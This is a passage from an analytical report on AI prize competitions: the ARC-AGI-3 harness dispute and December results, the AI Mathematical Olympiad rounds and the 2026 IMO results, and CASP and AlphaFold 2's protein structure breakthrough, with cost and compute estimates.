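With the Standard harness, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which that harness keeps. The gap may also be partly chance, as the foundation runs each test only once. The small differences between effort levels with the Provider Adapter may be partly chance for the same reason.

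Astra needed little exploration. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even after learning to finish the games. It now thinks a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once the model has learned a game's rules.

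The 99.9% run cost $342 a game, still far more than the foundation paid its human testers, who received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished.

### Part of the system, or engineering for the test?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. She also criticises a widely repeated comparison, which appeared in her own publication too, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score used the Provider Adapter and the second used the Standard harness.

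Her headline is overstated, though. With the Standard harness, Astra's score was eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction in July, the model reached only 38.3% on the public games. The adapter accounts for much of the gap between Astra's two scores, but it could not have brought the older model close to 99.9%.

The foundation set out the case against harnesses in *ARC-AGI-3*. It wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human ingenuity that went into the software around it. Human participants at the testing centre have had no coaching on strategy and use no outside tools, and the foundation believes a future AGI should manage under similar conditions. Running different companies' models in the same harness also makes it possible to rank them.

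As evidence, the foundation cited a test in which it hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then ran those harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game where it had previously scored 0%, but it still scored 0% on another. The foundation concluded that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Its example only partly supports this, because the game on which the model scored 97.1% was not among the three the researchers had seen.

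OpenAI replies that every test includes some harness, and that using one that discards reasoning is also a choice. It argues that because it trains and sells its models to keep their reasoning, a score obtained without it measures a configuration that customers don't use. The comparison with human testers arguably favours OpenAI, because the testers had no notepad or code but could remember why they had pressed the last key.

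Chollet's distinction settles most of this dispute. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of the games, OpenAI already used them in its ordinary products, and they helped Astra on games that the public had never seen, so it is hard to call them targeted engineering. A harness tuned on the 25 public games is much more suspect, at least until somebody tests it on hidden ones.

Since September the foundation has reported both kinds of result and labeled them. It had also predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models that companies sell, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. If companies keep building these ideas into their models, models and harnesses will become harder to distinguish each year.

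### The December results

By December the best models were scoring close to the maximum on the test when they used their own companies' adapters. Hamza Faisal's account of the 4 December ARC Prize results gives the scores.

| System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Standard harness is now the more useful of the two for comparing models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 2.5 points apart with adapters and more than 20 points apart without them. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than both without adapters.

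Tufa Labs won the Kaggle contest with 72.56%, and Fields Model, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second. No entry reached 100%, so the $700,000 went unclaimed. Tufa Labs won even though it had published its June system for everyone to copy, which suggests that a team can publish early without losing the contest.

Its score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's with the Standard harness, even though the system ran offline. But the contest used the private games, and Tufa Labs was free to design its own harness for them, the kind of engineering that the foundation tries to keep off its official leaderboard. The foundation also rewarded such engineering in the paper track, where first place went to Alexis Fox and colleagues, from the Duke team, for a harness that records everything the model saw and did and lets it search that record with code.

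### The next test

The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September they had described ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and a definite goal in every game, and named open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves as possible subjects for later tests. Invention will probably be harder to score, since a new idea can't be checked against an answer grid or measured by whether a system reaches the final level.

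The ARC Prize Foundation now expects to replace its benchmark with a new version about once a year, partly because every test of a commercial model exposes the semi-private problems a little more. It announced ARC-AGI-2 in December 2024, in the same post that reported o3-preview's scores on ARC-AGI-1. A year later, The Decoder reported that Poetiq's software had reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026.

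The organisers aim to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so they expect the target to change. They said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system to be AGI, and repeated this when Astra's score was nearly perfect. Still, the tests are becoming obsolete faster. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before any system passed 85% on its hidden puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

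Prize payouts have lagged behind the scores of commercial systems. The foundation moved its contest from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 before any entry had won the $600,000 for reaching 85% on the older test. Under the 2026 rules, the $700,000 for a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 will remain available next year, when the foundation will have shifted its focus to ARC-AGI-4.

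## The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) in November 2023 with a fund of $10 million. Half of the money is a grand prize. According to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, it will go to the first publicly shared AI model that enters an AIMO-approved competition and performs at the standard of a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The other half is for progress prizes.

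The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days, and must write full proofs. Graders award up to seven points per problem, so the maximum is 42. The gold-medal cutoff depends on how contestants score that year. It was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so the target for the $5 million is less fixed than the ARC Prize's 85%.

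AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* adds that the system must read the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that an expert panel can grade by the usual olympiad criteria. Its makers must also have followed AIMO's rules on public sharing by the time of the award. An older initiative, the IMO Grand Challenge, instead requires formal proofs that a computer can check. When AIMO launched, Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, welcomed the sharing rule and noted this difference, but he expected formal proof to be the best route to a gold medal.

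### Three rounds on Kaggle

Entries in the main progress rounds run offline on Kaggle and give a single number for each problem rather than a proof, so software can mark answers from thousands of teams instantly. Problem-setters therefore have to adapt olympiad questions to have numerical answers. One problem from the second round describes a triangle ABC and a construction that puts a point E on side BC. The length BE is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the solver has to find m + n. If BC is 108, CA is 126 and AB is 39, BE is 702/49 and the answer is 751. A solver is unlikely to guess 751, but it can find the answer by numerical calculation without proving anything.

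| Round | Difficulty | Run-time budget | Teams | Best score | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Below the IMO | Kaggle limits | 1,161 | 29/50 | $131,072 |
| 2025 | National olympiads | 5 hours on four L4 GPUs | Over 2,200 | 34/50 | $262,144 |
| 2026 | IMO level | 5 hours on one H100 GPU | Over 4,000 | 46/50 in April, before the final ranking | About $270,000 |

The scores understate the progress, because the problems became harder each time.

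Each round had two hidden sets of 50 problems, one for the public leaderboard during the contest and one for the final ranking. Under the 2024 terms, given in AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*, the top five teams shared $253,952. The rest of the $1.048 million purse, about $794,000, was for the first team to score at least 47 on both sets, and would roll over if no team did. No team came close in 2024 or 2025. By the third round, the award for reaching that score had grown to $1,589,248, almost exactly twice the original amount.

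To receive a prize in 2024, a team had to publish its code, method, data and model weights, which was more than the code and methods the ARC Prize required. But a team could start from a free model whose makers had never released its training data, so some of the data behind a winning entry could remain unpublished.

A team from Numina and Hugging Face won the first round. Its system generated 48 candidate solutions per problem and chose an answer by vote. ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports that the team released its model, datasets and training scripts.

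### NemoSkills and its 20 GPU-hours

Seven NVIDIA employees won the second round as NemoSkills. They had the same four processors as entrants in the 2025 ARC contest but only five hours, or 20 GPU-hours for 50 problems. One of the seven, Ivan Sorokin, later won that ARC contest as part of the two-person team NVARC.

Most of the team's work went into training data. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected 540,000 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics and used a language model to extract the questions and answers. The model also rewrote questions that asked for a proof so that they had a definite answer. Two large free models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then wrote 5.2 million solutions, and the team kept the 3.2 million that reached the expected answer. When the forum gave no usable answer, the team used the most common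 answer among the solutions as the expected one.

For its contest entry, the team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Base, a free model with 14 billion weights, for eight passes over 2.2 million of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It then trained a copy briefly on 15,000 solutions that used Python for difficult calculations, and averaged the weights of the two versions, with 70% from the Python version. With 16 attempts per problem and a vote on the answer, the merged model scored 69.1% on the team's own test problems, compared with 62.9% for the first version and 66.8% for the Python version.

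The published figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute. Solutions could be at most 16,384 tokens long, and the trained model's own solutions averaged about 11,000, so 10,000 tokens per training example is a reasonable guess.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Final run | 20 L4-hours, equal to about 2.5 H100-hours |
| Practice problems per test problem | 10,800 |
| Tokens read in the main training run | 2.2 million × 8 × 10,000 = 176 billion |
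| Arithmetic operations | 6 × 14 billion × 176 billion = 1.5 × 10²² |
| Time at 400 trillion operations a second | About 10,000 H100-hours |
| Training compute ÷ run-time compute | About 4,000 |

Dividing GPU-hours by GPU-hours gives a ratio of 500, but an H100 is roughly eight times as fast as an L4. Neither this ratio nor one adjusted for speed includes earlier training runs or the cost of generating the solutions. At $2 per million tokens, 2.2 million solutions of this length would cost $44,000, and about a third of what DeepSeek-R1 wrote was discarded. Generating the solutions probably cost more than the training run, which would cost about $20,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

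The team designed the rest of the entry around the five-hour limit. They stored the weights at lower precision, which made the model about 1.5 times as fast. They also used a small helper network to predict the next three tokens, which the main model then checked together. All three predictions were right about 65% of the time. The two changes raised the speed from 210 to 554 tokens a second. At that rate, five hours allows about 200,000 tokens per problem, enough for 16 solutions of average length instead of the six possible with the unmodified model. If the first four or five solutions agreed, the software cancelled the others and saved the time for later problems.

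The team had trained models to compare several solutions and choose the most promising. This beat a plain vote in its tests, but there was no time for it in the contest. A better model that the team finished near the end did not score well on Kaggle. It wrote about 10% more tokens per solution, and the time-saving scheme depended on finishing easy problems quickly. With one submission a day and a score out of only 50, the team had trouble telling real improvements from luck.

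This engineering seems less narrow than much of the work on ARC. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the company added the speed-ups to its open-source software and used data from the project to train a general model, Llama Nemotron Ultra. Igor Gitman, a member of the team, said NVIDIA would have been working on mathematical reasoning even without the prize, and that Kaggle offered a way to test the models on someone else's problems. The team gave its $262,144 in prize money to NVIDIA's charitable foundation.

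### o3-preview on the same problems

In March 2025, outside the contest and its limits, the AIMO organisers and OpenAI tested o3-preview, the unreleased model that had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, on 50 problems from the second round. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a paper by an entrant in the third round, reports that the commercial side solved all 50 with sufficient computing power, while the best open entry on Kaggle solved 34.

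The gap of 16 problems arose because o3-preview was a stronger model and was not held to the limit of 20 GPU-hours. NemoSkills' tests suggest that more computing would have closed part of the gap. With 16 attempts, its merged model found the right answer at least once on 81.3% of the test problems, but the vote picked it on only 69.1%. On a set of 50 problems, always picking the right answer when it appeared would have added about six. Closing the remaining gap of ten or so would have required a better model or many more attempts.

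The organisers returned to the comparison in September 2025 and argued that the gap between commercial and open models was shrinking. By then OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that anyone could enter in the next round.

### The third round

Entrants in the third round got one H100 for five hours, about twice the computing that four L4s provide in the same time. Scores rose almost at once, and a forum post from 1 December 2025, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), reported a top score of 38, four more than NemoSkills had managed on easier problems.

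Nitarach's system ran gpt-oss-120b without further training. The weights took up about 75 of the processor's 80 gigabytes of memory, which left room for eight attempts at a time. Each attempt could write and run Python code, and the software stopped early if four of the eight gave the same answer. The system scored an average of 39.3 over 21 submissions.

He then tried to improve it by giving some attempts different instructions, such as to start with small cases or to work backwards, since voting works best when the attempts contain different mistakes. None of his changes to the prompts or sampling reliably helped. The best single result, 41, came from telling the model to write code first, but the same setup scored 38 and 34 when he repeated it. Random sampling already made the attempts differ, and the special instructions mostly made each attempt a little worse.

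Changing the model affected the score far more. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with the same eight attempts. When Nitarach gave it 32 attempts, the score fell to 26 because each attempt had less time.

Identical submissions of the main system scored from 34 to 42. Nitarach estimated that one submission had a 5.6% chance of scoring at least 42. He made 42 submissions, and an entrant who submitted the same unchanged system that many times would have had about a 91% chance of getting a leaderboard score of at least 42. His submissions could have used up to 210 H100-hours, 42 times the official budget, on machines Kaggle provided free.

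The organisers ran gpt-oss-120b more often than the contest allowed. On the private problems, it solved about 45.5 of 50 at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 at least once in 100. A system that made 100 attempts and always recognised the right answer would have passed the threshold of 47. Making 100 attempts instead of eight would take roughly 60 H100-hours, which costs about $125 at $2 an hour. The compute budget therefore limited scores, but only for a team that could also choose well among its answers. Nitarach attributes the whole gap between his scores and 45.5 to poor answer selection, but part of it must come from having eight attempts instead of 20.

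The organisers also ran Nemotron-Cascade-2, an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights that had reportedly reached gold standard on the 2025 IMO problems. It did worse than gpt-oss-120b at every number of attempts, on both the public and the private set. A gold-standard result on six published problems is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do on 50 new ones in a different format.

The highest leaderboard score in Nitarach's April paper is 46, one short of the threshold. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement by Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), names Shuhei Kobayakawa as the author of the third-best solution. It also lists Yi-Chia Chen, who later won the ARC-AGI-2 contest under the name Fields Model, as the winner of two side awards, the MathCorpus Prize and the ProofPilot Prize.

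NII puts the prizes awarded that year at over $2.5 million. If prizes for the lower places were in the same proportion as in 2024, the top five teams would have shared about $520,000, so a total of $2.5 million would almost certainly include the $1,589,248 for reaching 47. Either a team passed that threshold at the end, or NII counted money that was offered but not awarded. It seems more likely that NII counted unawarded money if the 2024 wording still applied, because that wording required a score of 47 on the public set as well.

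Training could apparently still make a difference. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B among the round's three highest-ranked models. It has only eight billion weights, fewer than the gpt-oss-20b that did poorly in Nitarach's tests, so its team must have improved its results by some means other than size.

Štefánik and colleagues announced a follow-up contest to study the best AIMO entries. Mathematicians rewrite each problem as a template, like the triangle above with its side lengths left blank, so software can produce any number of variants. A model that solves the original but fails most variants is probably relying on a shortcut. Entrants must use a model's internal workings to predict which of its correct solutions will still work on the variants. In early trials, the variants could systematically mislead open models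 as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. High scores, even on problems nobody has seen before, therefore do not rule out brittle methods.

### Gold medals outside the prize

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which relied on formal methods, scored 28 of 42 at the IMO, one point short of gold. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35, the cutoff for gold, by solving five of the six problems. Both used general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, contrary to Renshaw's expectation. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that prediction markets had indicated a gold was unlikely that year. Google had its result graded in official collaboration with the IMO, while OpenAI arranged its own grading and announced first.

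Both systems reached the contest's target, but neither could win the $5 million because the companies did not publish their models. Similarly, o3-preview reached the target on the ARC puzzles but was not eligible for that contest's prize money.

A year later, AI systems earned full marks at the IMO. LRT's *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, described the perfect score on 23 July, a week after contestants sat the papers in Shanghai. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 and that several other groups reproduced the result. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports full marks for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, in an open harness that makes the model review and revise its solutions. Without that harness, the open models scored lower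 than GPT-5.6 on most of the olympiads compared.

NVIDIA officially entered the 2026 IMO with a system built on its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. The team included Gitman and Ivan Moshkov, both former members of NemoSkills. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official graders gave the system 30 points. The gold cutoff was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The system solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and got one point on each of the other two. One UK contestant won gold with 29 points, from full marks on the same four problems and one point on problem 6.

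The method has no equivalent in the Kaggle rounds, because the system has to judge whole proofs without an answer to check them against.

1. Three versions of the model write 384 proofs of each problem, following eight different sets of instructions.
2. Two of the versions judge every proof eight times each. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements find it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best, shows the models the criticisms, and asks for 192 revisions. It repeats this for up to eight rounds.
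4. All three versions grade the finalists from 0 to 7, with 48 grades per proof, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

The judges' scores were too high, implying a total of about 32, and a separate panel of AI models that graded the proofs afterwards reached a similar total. On problems 3 and 6, both panels gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded each proof only one point. Agreement among models was therefore poor evidence that a proof was correct on the hardest problems, apparently because the models missed the same errors.

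The run used 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 processors, equivalent to running about 530 processors for the full nine hours of the contest. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $19,000. Within the first 1,464 GPU-hours, the system had found all six proofs it submitted, and the remaining computation before the deadline did not improve its submission. After a further 890 GPU-hours, it produced a better attempt at problem 6, and independent mathematicians gave that attempt four points.

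This is 960 times the GPU-hours that AIMO allowed for 50 problems that year, and the processors were faster. The model has 550 billion weights. At four bits per weight, it needs 275 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of an H100.

Others report a far lower cost. Cline, which makes a coding tool, got a gold-standard score from a DeepSeek model for 12 cents. Cline counted the best of several attempts, whereas a contestant must choose one solution to submit, so the result overstates the model's performance. Even so, a hundred such attempts would have cost only $12.

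### Why nobody has won the $5 million

There is no sign that AIMO has awarded the grand prize. Polymarket's betting market *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* pays out only if AIMO or the IMO Grand Challenge recognises a winner. In August 2026, weeks after several models had reached gold standard or better, the market was still open and traders put the chance of a win under the sponsors' rules at 15%.

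NVIDIA's system appears to meet most of those rules. It read the organisers' problem statements and wrote proofs in natural language, and official IMO graders scored it above the gold cutoff. NVIDIA has released the trained models, training data, code and submitted proofs. But the result doesn't seem to have come from an AIMO-approved competition. AIMO Prize describes its prize as independent and not formally part of the IMO, so a gold-standard result at the IMO doesn't count automatically. The Kaggle rounds couldn't qualify a system for the grand prize either, because they collected numbers and the grand prize requires solutions that experts can grade.

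Closed systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol also face the requirement to share the model, which their makers are unlikely to do for $5 million. For open systems, the approval rule is probably the only serious obstacle, although a run-time budget like those on Kaggle would exclude NVIDIA's system too. The approval rule lets AIMO control when its target counts as met, which protects it from paying for a result on problems it didn't choose or supervise. The rule also kept the formal target open after several groups had reached its standard.

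### The fully open contest of June 2026

In June 2026 AIMO opened a contest much closer in format to the grand prize. According to AIMO Prize (2026), entries attempt six IMO-style problems and experts grade the proofs. Entrants may build only on three families of fully open base models: OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus. Their developers have released the training data and code along with the weights.

This excludes nearly every model that had done well before. Qwen2.5, which NemoSkills built its entry on, and gpt-oss-120b both have open weights, but their makers have not released the training data.

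The announcement gives no reason for the tighter rule. One likely reason is the fund's stated purpose of encouraging the open development of AI that can reason mathematically. In the third round, an entrant could score 39 out of 50 with a model that OpenAI had trained, without doing any training. Others can learn very little from such an entry about how to make a model good at mathematics. Access to the training data also lets others check whether it included a given problem, which is impossible with Qwen or gpt-oss.

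AIMO now also requires winning teams to supply detailed reports on their training as a condition of taking part, according to AIMO Interpretability Challenge (2026). If those reports include computing and data costs, they would provide the figures that outsiders have had to estimate for NemoSkills.

The restriction on base models will probably increase spending. Teams that start from a weaker model have to supply the missing skill through data collection and training that gpt-oss-120b had made unnecessary, which favours groups with large computing resources. For the interpretability contest, the organisers address this by lending computing time. Teams can apply for up to 10,000 H200 GPU-hours, about as much as NemoSkills' main training run would have taken on slightly slower chips.

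The rule's effect will also depend on where entrants get their training solutions. NemoSkills trained its model on millions of solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. If teams can train OLMo on proofs by GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, they will be able to publish every example they used, but much of the model's skill will still come from models whose training outsiders cannot inspect.

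## CASP: protein structure prediction without a purse or a compute cap

Every two years since 1994, CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested programs that predict the shapes of proteins. It offers no prize money and sets no winning score or limit on computing. At the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most test proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them.

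### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, drawn from 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Researchers can read the sequence cheaply from genes, but measuring the shape is slow. To do so, they scatter X-rays off protein crystals, image frozen samples with an electron microscope (cryo-EM), or use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR).

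*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the AlphaFold 2 paper, reports that determining a single protein's structure in the laboratory takes months to years. Laboratories had by then determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Researchers had been trying for more than 50 years to compute a protein's structure from its sequence instead.

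### How a round works

CASP needs proteins whose shapes a laboratory has measured, or soon will, but that no entrant can look up. Laboratories normally deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive. For its 2026 round, CASP (2026) asks laboratories to offer structures that are not yet public. They can still deposit these structures in the PDB, which holds them back, currently for eight weeks. CASP asks the laboratories to block public access to any other information about the shapes.

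The organisers then publish the sequence with two deadlines. Automatic servers, which must run without human help, typically get three days. Human groups can use any software, read the literature and correct models by hand. They have usually had three weeks, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. A group can submit several models of a protein but marks one as its first choice.

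Independent assessors compare the models with the laboratory structures. At first they know the groups only by number, and they may not enter the categories they judge or hear from entrants directly. The only openness rule is that each group must describe its method in a short abstract. Groups don't have to publish code, but a group that submits no abstract gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference.

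CASP's test set is harder to exploit than the ARC Prize's because every round uses new proteins and entrants get no running score to tune their systems against. They can practise on the whole PDB, including the proteins from earlier rounds.

### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test total score. The software lays the predicted chain over the measured one and checks the central carbon atom of each amino acid. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, it finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their correct positions, and averages the four:

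GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a model places 120 of them within 1 Å, 160 within 2 Å, 180 within 4 Å and 190 within 8 Å. The percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 95, and their average gives the model a score of 81.25 out of 100.

The obvious alternative is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. A few large errors can dominate it, as two hypothetical models of the same protein illustrate.

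| Model | RMSD | GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|
| 180 amino acids 0.5 Å off, and a loose tail of 20 that is 30 Å off | 9.5 Å | 90 |
| All 200 amino acids 3 Å off | 3.0 Å | 50 |

A biologist would almost certainly prefer the first model, which gets everything right except the tail, but its RMSD is three times as high. Jumper and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the worst 5% of positions when they report an RMSD.

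To rank groups, the assessors convert each group's score on a protein into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that protein, and add up the z-scores. Because z-scores are relative, the least bad model gets a high one even in a year when every model is bad.

### Slow progress, then two jumps

In the early rounds, assessors mostly tested whether the methods were useful at all. Some groups built models by copying from related proteins of known structure, and others tried to calculate the shape from physics. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement on moderately hard proteins from the mid-1990s to 2016, while difficult ones remained intractable.

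Comparing related proteins to work out which positions touch, an idea from those years, became essential. Suppose position 12 in a protein carries a positive charge, position 80 carries a negative one, and the two attract each other. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the other. Positions that change together across thousands of related proteins therefore probably touch, and a program that finds enough of these contacts can determine the protein's shape.

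DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered in 2018, at CASP13. The first version of AlphaFold used a neural network to estimate the distances between amino acids from such patterns. It came first, with a summed z-score of 52.8 on the hardest proteins, compared with 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. CASP describes 2018 as the first time programs correctly computed the overall fold of most proteins.

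For CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind replaced its earlier system with a completely different one. The new system, AlphaFold 2, had a median GDT_TS of 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* places in the range of experimental structures.

| CASP14 result | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error of the backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
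| Summed z-score | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| GDT_TS on the hardest proteins | Usually over 80 | Under 60 |

AlphaFold 2, which competed as group 427, produced models so good that the assessors suspected cheating. In August 2020 one assessor, Nick Grishin, told a meeting that group 427 was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". Another laboratory offered a membrane protein from a microbe as an extra target. It had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for years to work out the structure from them, so no entrant could have seen the answer. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80, and the next best groups about 55. The laboratory then used AlphaFold 2's model to solve the structure.

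### Inside AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The network keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, describing how the two probably lie relative to each other. In each of 48 successive blocks, it uses each table to update the other.

The blocks also compare positions in threes. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart, so an estimate of 15 Å must be wrong. The last stage converts the tables into coordinates, and the system feeds its result back through the whole network several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the predicted structure is. Google DeepMind (2021) acknowledged that the design drew on intuitions about protein physics and geometry, which are priors in Chollet's terms.

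An earlier version of AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of about 356,000 proteins. Three quarters of the final version's training examples came from those predictions and the rest from the PDB. The engineers trained it on cropped chains and reduced sets of related sequences so that it wouldn't simply reproduce the earlier predictions. Adding the predicted structures to the training data considerably improved its accuracy.

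### What the entry cost

The training was fairly cheap. One run used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 processors for about 11 days, or 34,000 core-hours, which would cost $34,000 at an assumed $1 per core-hour. The entry used five trained models, and the synthetic data required an earlier one, so the final training would have cost about $200,000 at most. Each core performs at most about 60 trillion operations a second, so a single run used fewer than 7.5 × 10²¹ operations. That upper limit is half the estimate for NemoSkills' main run in the second AIMO round.

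Staff probably cost far more. The paper has 34 authors, all but one at DeepMind. If 20 of them had worked full time for the two years between contests, at $250,000 a year each, they would have cost $10 million, not counting the cost of discarded experiments.

A run-time budget would hardly have affected the entry, except on very long proteins. On a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017, each of the five models took 9.2 minutes for a protein of 384 amino acids, or 46 minutes in total. At that speed, the 48 GPU-hours that the ARC Prize allowed in 2025 would cover about 60 such proteins. A protein of 2,500 amino acids, however, took 18 hours per model. After the contest, the team found that it could skip most of the repeated passes with almost no loss of accuracy, which made the network eight times faster.

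### Did CASP cause the breakthrough?

In The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, CASP co-founder John Moult says that without CASP's clear proof that certain fashionable methods were "duds", the field would have persisted with them for years. He also thinks the contest helped to attract DeepMind. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph quotes him as saying that the company chose a problem on which it could demonstrate success "in a clean way", to itself as well as to the world.

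This is plausible, but it is the view of CASP's own founder. DeepMind's paper gives a scientific motive, the gap between known sequences and known structures, and calls CASP the gold-standard test of accuracy. CASP gave DeepMind a blind comparison with 145 other entries that outsiders had to believe, which DeepMind could not easily have produced itself. Without CASP, if DeepMind had announced that it had solved a 50-year-old problem on its own test set, it would have faced years of argument.

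The contest alone cannot have been enough, because it ran for 24 years before the first jump. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits decades of experimental work on protein structures and the gradual development of statistical methods, to which DeepMind added new neural networks. The evidence that data mattered is especially strong. When DeepMind reran the CASP14 proteins without either of two large collections of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater, mean accuracy fell by 6.1 GDT points, and accuracy on a few proteins fell by more than 20. Removing only one collection lowered the mean by less than a point, because the two overlap.

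CASP added RNA in 2022, with the same kind of blind test and many of the same groups, which created something close to a natural experiment. Deep learning had transformed protein prediction by then, but in both 2022 and 2024 it did no better on RNA than older methods. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), their overview of the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues say the most likely reason is a shortage of training data. The PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. RNA is also chemically different from protein, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a good contest evidently isn't enough to produce an advance like AlphaFold when data is scarce.

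*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) similarly reports that leading general-purpose coding agents predict protein structures reasonably well when they can search sequence and structure databases, but much worse when they can't.

DeepMind's wealth mattered too, though probably more for paying a large team than for buying processors. In July 2021 *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* introduced RoseTTAFold, an academic system whose accuracy approached that of AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. Its developers had explored related ideas after DeepMind presented its system at the CASP conference, so CASP helped spread the method before DeepMind published it.

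On balance, public data and deep learning made the solution possible around 2020, and CASP influenced who attempted it and how quickly others accepted the result. Someone would probably have solved the problem within a few years even without CASP.

### Engineering for the test, or for biology?

AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on proteins outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that had entered the PDB after its training data ended and had no close relative in that data. The median error was 1.46 Å, higher than the 0.96 Å at CASP14, but CASP14 scored parts of proteins separately, while the later figure also includes errors in how the parts fit together. CASP's proteins are harder on average than a random new PDB entry, so the contest is a fairly demanding test.

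*AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* discusses three CASP14 proteins with NMR data. For two of them, AlphaFold's model fitted the data as well as or better than the experimental structure. The experimental structure fitted better for the third protein, which moves a lot.

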